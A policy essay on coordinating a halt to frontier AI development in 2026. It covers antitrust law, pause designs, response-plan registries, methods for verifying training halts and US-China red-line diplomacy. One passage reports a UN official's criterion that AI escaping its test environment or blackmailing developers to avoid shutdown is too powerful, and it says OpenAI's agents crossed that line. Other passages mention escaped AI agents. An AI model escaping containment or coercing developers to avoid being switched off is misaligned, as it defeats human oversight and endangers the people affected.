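Rivals who agree to produce less usually break the law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal "per se", which means courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output are a classic example. Felstead warns that a coordinated pause could fall into this group, since direct competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

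Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The US Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that judges might be more sympathetic about AI, because most of the people at risk from a catastrophe are not customers who chose the product. But even if a company might win in the end, its lawyers have to consider that private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses, and that state attorneys general can bring cases that federal officials would leave alone.

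The first such case came within a week of Amodei's essay. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's company, over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a complaint with no leaked documents or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs rely on public statements:

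1. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver.
2. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law.
3. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. The court may well find that a series of essays and interviews does not amount to an agreement. Still, the complaint gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against the communication that an assurance game depends on.

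Just Security reports that in-house lawyers consider the law too unclear for them to let technical staff contact their counterparts at other companies about security. This caution could be harmful in an emergency like the Hugging Face break-in, when two companies needed to compare server names and stolen credentials.

In 2024, US regulators withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened a joint inquiry into replacing them, with comments due by 24 April 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026). The agencies could use new guidelines to say when a court should weigh the reasons for a pause, but the guidelines would not bind private plaintiffs.

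AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration worried that established companies would use the exemption to keep out challengers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. A broad exemption would be much easier to abuse than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

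Some lawyers think the companies don't need either. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to several contributors and offered one possible answer, that courts can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation. This argument is more persuasive for sharing test methods or warning of an attack than for agreeing to stop selling. A two-hour pause of one faulty product would probably be easier to defend than an open-ended limit on progress, because the companies could show that the pause lasted no longer than the danger required.

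### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed plan for pausing together in 2023. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses work on similar models and withholds related research.
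3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The plan has four versions, which differ in what obliges a developer to pause when a rival's model fails. The legal risks in the table are Felstead's assessment. The last column applies the two-developer game.

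| Version | What obliges developers to pause | Antitrust risk | Effect on the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure only | Low, if each company really decides alone | Little; a developer still has to guess what its rival will do |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | High; a court might condemn it outright | Creates a penalty and a duty to notify |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells each developer when to pause | Lower, but still real | Adds a common source of information and some penalty |
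| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None for companies that comply | Creates a penalty that the state enforces |

According to Felstead, a pause is more likely to hold if companies commit to it, notify each other, check compliance and punish cheats, but these same steps help a plaintiff prove that competitors made an agreement. Companies most need a binding pact when they face a prisoner's dilemma, yet that is the kind of agreement competition law is most likely to forbid them to make by themselves.

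The mutual auditor is a clever compromise because the companies make no promises to each other and an independent expert applies tests that leave little discretion. But if one company fails a test, another company's product still comes off the market, so a court may treat the separate contracts as a single agreement between the companies. The auditor's clients would also put it under great pressure, because its decision could cost them all their income on the same day.

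A law solves both problems, because it supplies the penalty and gives companies a complete defense against antitrust claims. Felstead thought in June that no such law was imminent. The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could already, with little preparation, require American companies to pace their work. The government may have enough practical influence over the companies to do this, but an order based on influence would be easier to challenge or reverse than a statute.

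All four versions leave room to dispute which models are "similar". If one company's model fails a hacking test, its rivals will say their own models are different, and nobody can check without testing those too. Companies may also prefer lenient tests, since under the plan a strict one can shut down the whole industry. The plan would work better if the auditor chose the tests and every model above a fixed score counted as similar.

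### A registry of response plans

Under Mengesha's registry of if-then plans, a company would only have to file its own plan, without promising to do what its rivals do, and the other parties could prepare accordingly. This might be enough in an assurance game, because a developer that has read its rival's plan no longer has to guess whether the rival is more than 50% likely to stop.

The prisoner's dilemma requires stronger incentives, so Mengesha suggests rewards in addition to the bond that a company would lose for ignoring its own trigger. In the game's payoff units, a bond worth 2 would be large enough if regulators noticed at least 51% of failures to act. A good plan could earn a company lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computing power or the right to bid for government contracts. Regulators could also decide how often to audit a company based on the quality of its plan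 and its ability to carry it out.

Mengesha argues that companies have reason to prefer vague plans, since a precise plan limits what managers can do later and shows regulators and rivals which trade-offs the company is willing to make. Preparation also benefits everyone, but the company that prepares pays for it. He expects some companies to file impressive plans that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out, and others to lobby for a short list of scenarios. In his proposal, an independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios, to make that lobbying harder.

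A basic registry would need a set of scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans. A single country or a few companies could start one, as long as their procedures could later be made compatible with those of others. A registry would be much easier to set up than a treaty, and it would probably cause less legal trouble than a contract to pause, because each company files its own plan with a public authority. It would still need rules on who sees what, because if rivals could read that a company will stop selling whenever they stop, a court might treat the filings as an agreement.

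The registry's main weakness is that a company with a plan may not carry it out. Exercises would show whether a company can reach its engineers at night, but not whether its executives would give up a month's income. Drafters could test that willingness on a small scale by starting with minor responses, such as delaying a release by three days, and adding more demanding ones after companies had kept their word a few times.

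### How to check a halt

Anthropic's June offer depended on verification systems that did not yet exist. According to Felstead, the company's conditions were that several well-resourced developers in several countries would stop on the same terms, and that each would confirm that the others had stopped. How they could confirm this depends on whether they promised to stop a service or a training run.

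Anyone can send a public AI service a request to check whether it has stopped. A company might cheat by selling the same model under another name. Investigators could then send the suspect service a few hundred questions and compare its answers with answers recorded from the original. A close match would justify further investigation. They can't run this test on a service that only one private customer or the company's own staff can use, so they would need the operator's records or an insider's help.

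A training run has no customers, so outsiders have no service to query. But it needs a lot of chips and electricity, and there are four main ways to look for it.

Electricity companies already meter data centres, and satellites can spot cooling equipment and construction. Power data are good evidence that a whole site has gone idle, but they don't reliably show what a busy site is doing. Suppose a site normally draws 100 megawatts, 70 for training and 30 for serving customers. If training stops, the draw should fall towards 30. But if the company uses the freed chips to serve paying customers, which the pact may allow, the draw climbs back to 100 and outsiders can't tell that training has stopped. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to distinguish from ordinary service because the model spends much of its time producing answers.

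**Chip records.** Inspectors could learn more from the chips themselves:

1. The parties list every advanced chip and where it is, starting from manufacturers' sales records.
2. Each chip or server records which jobs it ran, and at intervals saves a digital fingerprint of the model it was training.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and examine their records.
4. They repeat a short piece of a recorded job and check that it gives the same result.

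If 5% of a company's chips are secretly training a model, a random sample of 60 chips will include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If the company uses only 1% of its chips, the same sample will include one about 45% of the time, and inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips to reach 95%. These are upper limits on the chance of detection, since inspectors also have to recognise a forged record. With a 45% chance of detection, the penalty in the prisoner's dilemma would have to exceed 2.2 to deter cheating.

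Parts of this exist. Manufacturers know whom they sold chips to, and data-centre operators keep job records for scheduling and billing. But owners can alter their own records, and a complete list of chips would have to include resold and smuggled ones. Engineers still have to build records that owners cannot forge and that inspectors can read without seeing the model's weights. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security bill in the US Congress would require exported advanced chips to have a way of confirming their location. That would help complete the list, but inspectors could not tell from a chip's location what it is computing.

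Inspectors can count machines, compare them with the list, look at network connections and interview staff. Banking and nuclear inspectors already use similar methods, which need no new technology, but AI inspectors lack the right of entry. Companies will not admit a rival's engineers, so the inspectors would have to work for a neutral body that both sides trust with trade secrets. Visits are also occasional, so a company can move a training run to another site or delay it until the inspectors leave.

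**Outside evaluators** who work inside the company every day are harder to avoid. Amodei wants them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. This is the newest method in use, and the only one that could show that a company had stopped its small experiments as well as its large runs. That matters for a halt to automated research, where a good idea tested on a few dozen chips might contribute more than another month of computing.

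Bank supervisors answer to the state, though, while Anthropic invited its own evaluators. A company that invites evaluators could dismiss them, or move sensitive work where they can't see it, when their report matters most. An agreement could require the company to give notice before ending their access, and let rivals resume work if it ends access without notice. It should also let evaluators confirm to the other parties that a halt is in place, without revealing anything else.

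| Method | Stopped service | Stopped training run | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test requests | Strong for public services | No use | Yes |
| Power use | Useful if the whole site should be quiet | Useful if the whole site should be quiet | Yes, but rivals lack access to the meters |
| Chip records | Useful for private and internal services | Potentially strong | In part; forgery-proof records still to build |
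| Inspections | Useful | Useful, but occasional | Methods exist; rights of entry do not |
| Embedded evaluators | Strong inside the company | Strong inside the company | At Anthropic; promised by OpenAI |

An honest company can also fail a check. OpenAI found another version of the model family behind the Hugging Face break-in six days after staff reported the whole family shut down. If a pact treated every such discovery as cheating, companies would have a reason to stop searching. The pact could instead penalize a company less for a copy it finds and reports itself than for one that inspectors find.

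Until better chip records exist, companies could halt in ways that others can already check. They could promise to switch off named buildings completely, which a power meter would show, or to withdraw a public service, which any customer could confirm. Such a halt would idle more equipment than one that stopped only the dangerous work, but that might be acceptable for a few days if it made the halt credible.

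## What divides governments

A halt that lasts for weeks needs penalties and inspectors, and only governments can supply both. They disagree about whether there should be limits on AI, what those limits should cover and who should set them. The views of the United States and China matter most, because developers there build most frontier models.

### The United States and China

President Trump set out the American position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He refused to "stifle growth" of something he expects to be "bigger than the industrial revolution", and said the Justice Department would watch AI closely instead. He also likened people who warn of AI disasters to those who, he said, had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within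 12 years. The UN climate report he was referring to made no such prediction, according to Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026).

The better argument from Trump's officials concerns China. In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports. That lead would shrink if American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not. The administration also distrusts the forums where countries discuss AI. In its AI Action Plan, quoted in Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, it objects that too many international efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies.

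The US administration accepts some limits on AI. In June it cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models without warning. It mainly resists letting anyone else decide on such limits. US officials might therefore accept a shared trigger that activates each country's own emergency powers more readily than an international body that can order a shutdown.

China's president, Xi, sounds more cooperative than Trump. Standing beside Trump at the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI development is "always under human control". That morning Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), China's tone lets it present itself as the responsible power and could help it persuade the United States to loosen export controls on advanced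 chips. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and promised developing countries a share in the technology.

International rules against withholding technology would serve China's interests, but foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres or limits on the open-weight models that Chinese companies release would not. Xi's speeches are weak evidence of what he would sign until somebody proposes such terms to Chinese negotiators.

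### Évian and the technology stability board

G7 leaders met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026, days after the American order had led Anthropic to take both models offline worldwide. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined them for a working lunch. Altman asked for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and provide impartial risk analysis, according to Newsday (2026). Amodei and Hassabis proposed a US-led alliance to set rules, but the lunch produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

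The order shifted much of the discussion from safety to access. French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist" and pleaded with Trump not to keep the best AI within the US. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use advanced American models, partly for cyber defence (techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)).

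The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asks finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's opportunities and risks, and a group of cyber experts to share more information, but it sets no limits or thresholds. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, which would be useful if they later wanted a shared trigger for a coordinated response.

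America's partners want both protection from frontier AI and reliable access to it, and a plan for shutting models down puts those aims in conflict. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that week that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). A country whose companies had just lost access to two models overnight will want a say in what triggers a shutdown before it joins any agreement to switch models off.

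In September, Carney said that a global "technology stability" body, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, would make sense. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, then told G7 counterparts that the body would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The political risk firm Eurasia Group had earlier proposed a similar "Geotechnology Stability Board".

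The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members come from 25 jurisdictions, including the United States and China. The board can't compel them to act, but they promise to apply its standards and they review one another's progress. Each year it publishes a list of the world's most important banks, which automatically face capital surcharges. An AI board could similarly publish a list of the most important models and leave each country's regulators to act on it.

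But every member of the financial board supervises its own banks, while most members of an AI board would have no frontier developer to supervise. They could test a model before its release only if the developer or its home government agreed, or if they made testing a condition of selling in their markets. Carney has raised the idea of global rules with China's leaders as well as with allies. The Canadian summary of his 17 November talks with Xi included no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026)). The next day he called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026)). On 3 December Solomon was still telling reporters that a board had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*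 (2026)).

### Countries with little AI industry

Most governments can't license or tax a frontier developer, though their citizens face the same risks as everyone else. UN Secretary-General Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that most states have had little say in the technologies that will shape their futures (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

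These governments want different things. In his General Assembly speech in September, Brazil's President Lula called for regulation of AI and the big technology companies. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Both positions make sense for a country that buys its AI from abroad, since it can be harmed by a dangerous model or by losing access to a useful one.

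Governments in Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and mainland East Asia have reason to be suspicious of a treaty on red lines, because they were absent from earlier negotiations. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, helped to negotiate its 2024 convention on AI. Five were Latin American and the rest were wealthy, but none came from these regions. If a treaty on red lines were drafted in the same way, these governments would be asked to enforce triggers they had no part in choosing.

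### Capabilities or uses

Governments can forbid certain uses of AI, or they can forbid models with certain abilities. Limits on uses keep useful technology available. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair them or a thief exploit them, and the law can punish the thief. Countries without a frontier developer can also enforce such limits, because the users are in their jurisdiction.

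The argument for limiting capabilities is that the first forbidden use of a model may be a catastrophe. Training largely determines what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits those capabilities. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said in September that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its test environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. By that standard, OpenAI's agents crossed the line in July. Türk's examples are easy to observe, but an escape may also mean that the test environment was badly built.

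Existing laws mostly follow the first approach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the European Union and countries that influence how AI is used or regulated but host no frontier developer. It draws on the original legal and policy texts, including drafts and national strategies, and records each provision separately. It records both rules and confirmed absences of rules in four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous AI and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. The figures are as of 30 July 2026.

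| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with provisions in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with provisions in all four | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Share of provisions in binding law | 22% |
| Binding instruments that don't define general-purpose AI | About three-quarters |
| Prohibitions on uses for each prohibition on capabilities | Almost 4 |
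| Jurisdictions outside the EU where model developers have a binding duty to evaluate | None |

Suppose a foreign company releases a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. In a country that regulates only how AI is used, making the agent is a crime, but officials may have no grounds to act against the model until somebody tries. To enforce a red line on capabilities, they would need a legal definition of the models it covers, a body to test them and the power to keep a failing model off the market. Schwab and colleagues find that definitions are mostly in guidance and strategy documents, and that almost none of the evaluation bodies can act on their results.

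The study's strength is its detail, since a national strategy can be impressive without obliging anyone to do anything. But counting provisions has limits, because one enforceable EU duty may matter more than a dozen guidelines, and the text of a law doesn't show whether officials enforce it. One of the five researchers works at The Future Society, which helped to organise the Global Call, and CeSIA's director helped to check the findings. Neither is neutral about red lines, but other researchers can check the study's reading of the laws against the published texts.

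They conclude that countries can close many of these gaps at home before the world agrees on which capabilities to prohibit. A parliament could now give its evaluation body the power to suspend a model, and add the international threshold later. The country could then also contribute to a synchronised response, which most of the twenty could not do at present.

The study was designed to test an argument by the policy writer Anton Leicht, who thinks such countries should concentrate on how people deploy AI. He thinks they can't use their own laws to constrain frontier developers, and that trying to has become counterproductive. The study shows what governments have written down, so it can't settle whether a foreign developer would obey.

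### Binding law or voluntary pledges

Guterres argued in November that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold the makers to account, and that AI needs the same standard. The lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that the companies' own warnings make international legal efforts urgent. A binding rule also protects a cautious company from a reckless rival, which a voluntary pledge can't do.

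Supporters of voluntary pledges can argue that they are faster than treaties. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, and a threshold written into it might be out of date before the vote. Schwab and colleagues cite practitioners who expect "convergence through practice", in which pledges gradually become common tests and standards that customers demand. This is plausible for testing, since a bank may refuse to buy an untested model, but much less plausible for a shutdown, because customers would lose the service.

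Governments could treat procedures and thresholds differently. They could make procedural duties binding, such as notifying other countries and maintaining a working shutdown mechanism, and keep the thresholds in an annex that experts can revise without a new treaty.

Some Europeans hope that EU law will serve in place of a treaty, as it did for data protection, where many companies applied European rules everywhere. Researchers disagree about whether AI developers will do the same. A developer can sell the same model in every market and write extra documents only for EU regulators. However, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so signatories may find it cheaper to adopt them worldwide than to maintain a separate European version.

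### The UN or a smaller coalition

Every country has a voice at the UN, and the UN's scientific panel on AI gives them all the same evidence. That matters a good deal in an emergency, because an escaped AI agent could end up on servers in any country. But agreement among more than 190 governments is slow, and the United States and China can each veto action by the Security Council.

A small group such as the G7 can move faster, but it leaves out China. China's own organisation excludes the West, so each camp might write thresholds that the other ignores.

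A synchronised response depends at first on the few countries with frontier developers, large cloud providers or factories that make advanced chips. Signatures from 150 others would not make up for the absence of the United States or China. A body like the Financial Stability Board, which includes both, therefore looks more useful for agreeing on triggers than the G7 or a General Assembly vote. Wider membership would matter more once copies of a dangerous model had spread. Countries that joined late would also be more likely to cooperate if they had helped to draft the rules.

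### Military systems and secret findings

Governments usually exempt their armed forces from AI rules. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. Officials argue that no state will let a rival inspect its weapons, and that a country that obeyed a limit while its enemy secretly broke it could lose a war. Without some exemption, the countries with the strongest armed forces probably wouldn't sign an agreement on red lines.

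A broad military exemption could defeat the purpose, however, because a company could evade a red line by moving a forbidden model to a defence contract. Guterres warned in November that the line between civilian and military technology is blurring, and he wants negotiations on a binding treaty covering autonomous weapons. A narrower compromise would leave weapons out but still require governments to warn others if a military model escaped. They would have to explain how to recognise and stop the model, but not what it was for.

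Governments also disagree about sharing what they learn about AI risks. In September Guterres said the countries leading in AI must share information about emerging safety risks. Security agencies have a serious objection, because a description of a dangerous flaw can help an attacker use it and may also reveal how the agency found it.

Secrecy makes a joint response hard to organise. Anthropic said the concern behind the June order did not justify it, and foreign governments couldn't judge who was right. An ally that can't see the evidence can't tell a safety measure from a trade restriction, and has little reason to impose the same restriction on its own companies. Most countries also lack the classified channels through which Britain learned of December's cryptographic weaknesses. A standing international group of experts could vouch for secret findings, but the United States and China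 would each have to let the other's experts take part.

### Would limits freeze the lead?

Trump's officials fear that a slowdown would let China catch up, while Pakistan fears that safety rules will keep poorer countries behind. Either could be right, depending on the kind of limit imposed.

An agreement could help or hurt countries that are behind in AI, depending on its terms. Suppose the leading country's best model scores 100 on some scale of ability, while a follower's scores 80 and improves by 10 a year. If an agreement stops everyone at 100, the follower catches up in two years. If it instead requires a licence that costs hundreds of millions of dollars in tests and security, the leader can pay but the follower may have to stay at 80. A ban on open-weight models could also hold followers back, because many countries rely on these models to avoid dependence on foreign companies.

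Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries is a bigger danger than powerful AI. He cited his team's use of a Chinese open-weight model during the July break-in. Roytburg adds that only a few well-funded companies could easily comply with the testing regime that OpenAI and Anthropic want.

Supporters of limits can reply that the leading country would give up the most under a cap, and that a model able to help build a biological weapon endangers poor countries too. The objection is still strong enough to affect how limits are designed. Governments could pay for smaller developers' tests, and countries that accept a limit could be guaranteed access to the models below it.

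### The lines that the United States and China share

The two governments have agreed on two limits, both military. In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump and Xi reached an understanding that extends human control to other major military decisions.

The nuclear line was the easiest to agree on because neither side had to give up anything it wanted. No company sells nuclear launch decisions, so the agreement hurt no business. A leader also has good reason to keep control of the arsenal whatever the rival does, since a machine's mistake could start a war that destroys both countries. Neither president therefore had to trust the other or demand inspections. The promise still has some value because a future government might be tempted to build a partly automatic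 retaliation system, as the Soviet Union did during the Cold War.

The Shenzhen line is harder to keep because, in a fight between drone swarms, the side that waits for a person to approve each move may lose. This probably explains why the understanding covers only "major" decisions.

It is unclear what the understanding covers, because Bessent described it in two ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to take part in every decision a drone makes in flight, while under the second a general could approve an operation and leave all later decisions to machines.

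"Involved" is just as vague. An officer who approves 1,000 targets in a ten-hour shift has 36 seconds for each. That officer is involved, but will probably accept nearly everything the system suggests. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work in practice. Nor have they announced how either side could detect a breach of these red lines or what would follow one.

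### What the arms treaties show

Campaigners point out to doubters that rival powers have agreed to give up dangerous technology before. The three best-known examples differ greatly.

| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Mine Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Countries without nuclear weapons must not acquire them; five others may keep theirs while they negotiate disarmament | Nobody may make, keep or use chemical weapons | Nobody may make, keep or use anti-personnel mines |
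| Time to signature | 10 years from Ireland's first proposal (1958–68) | 13 years from the start of a dedicated working group (1980–93) | 14 months from Canada's invitation (1996–97) |
| Verification | International inspectors check nuclear material in countries without the weapons | Inspectors visit military sites and private chemical plants | Governments report on themselves each year |
| Important countries outside | China and France until 1992; India, Israel and Pakistan still | No great power; Egypt, Israel and North Korea | United States, Russia, China and India |

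The Global Call gave governments 15 months to agree on red lines, almost exactly as long as the landmine campaign needed. But the mine ban moved that quickly because its supporters went ahead without the largest military powers or routine inspections. The ban has also proved fragile, with five European members leaving since late 2025 because they want mines to defend themselves against Russia. One of them is Finland, whose president initiated the Call for Control.

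The nuclear treaty is the clearest case of a limit that preserved the leading countries' advantage. In return for not building the bomb, countries without nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament, which they still complain has not been kept. But the treaty has done better than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. The "trusted partners" idea could become a similar bargain for AI if countries got access to advanced models in return for accepting limits.

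The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most useful precedent for AI because it covers an industry that makes legitimate products. Private companies admit inspectors under rules that protect their trade secrets. Members finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023. But inspectors can't guarantee compliance. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons.

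Sceptics reply that these treaties are poor precedents for AI. Governments bought and controlled the weapons in these treaties, while private companies are building frontier AI for a huge market. Factories and missiles are hard to hide, but a thief can copy a model's weights onto a few disks. Models also change so fast that a treaty negotiated over ten years would be many generations out of date. Leicht adds that no international instrument can bind a US government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity.

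Whether Washington would agree to shared red lines depends on what it thinks it would gain. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Similarly, neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to have a model that can design a pathogen. Amodei suggested to the Security Council in September that countries start with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. The ban would add little to the existing biological weapons treaty, which has no inspectors. A joint rule on how developers test models for the ability to design pathogens, and how they secure the models that have it, would add much more and require both countries to give up relatively little.

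### The end-of-2026 goal

By 5 December, less than four weeks before the Global Call's deadline, governments had not agreed on a list of red lines or announced negotiations on one. They will almost certainly miss the deadline. Transformer had predicted at the launch that American opposition would be an obstacle. In September 2026, Türk asked the countries that develop AI or supply its parts to agree on red lines, and complained, "The need for AI governance is widely acknowledged, but where is the action?"

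Guterres in effect moved the deadline in November, when he asked for a framework within a year. It would cover common baselines for frontier systems, shared methods for verifying risks, and independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with a decision on tariffs still pending. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI. The G20 includes both countries with frontier developers and created the board that Carney wants to copy, so it may give the campaigners a better chance than the UN deadline did.
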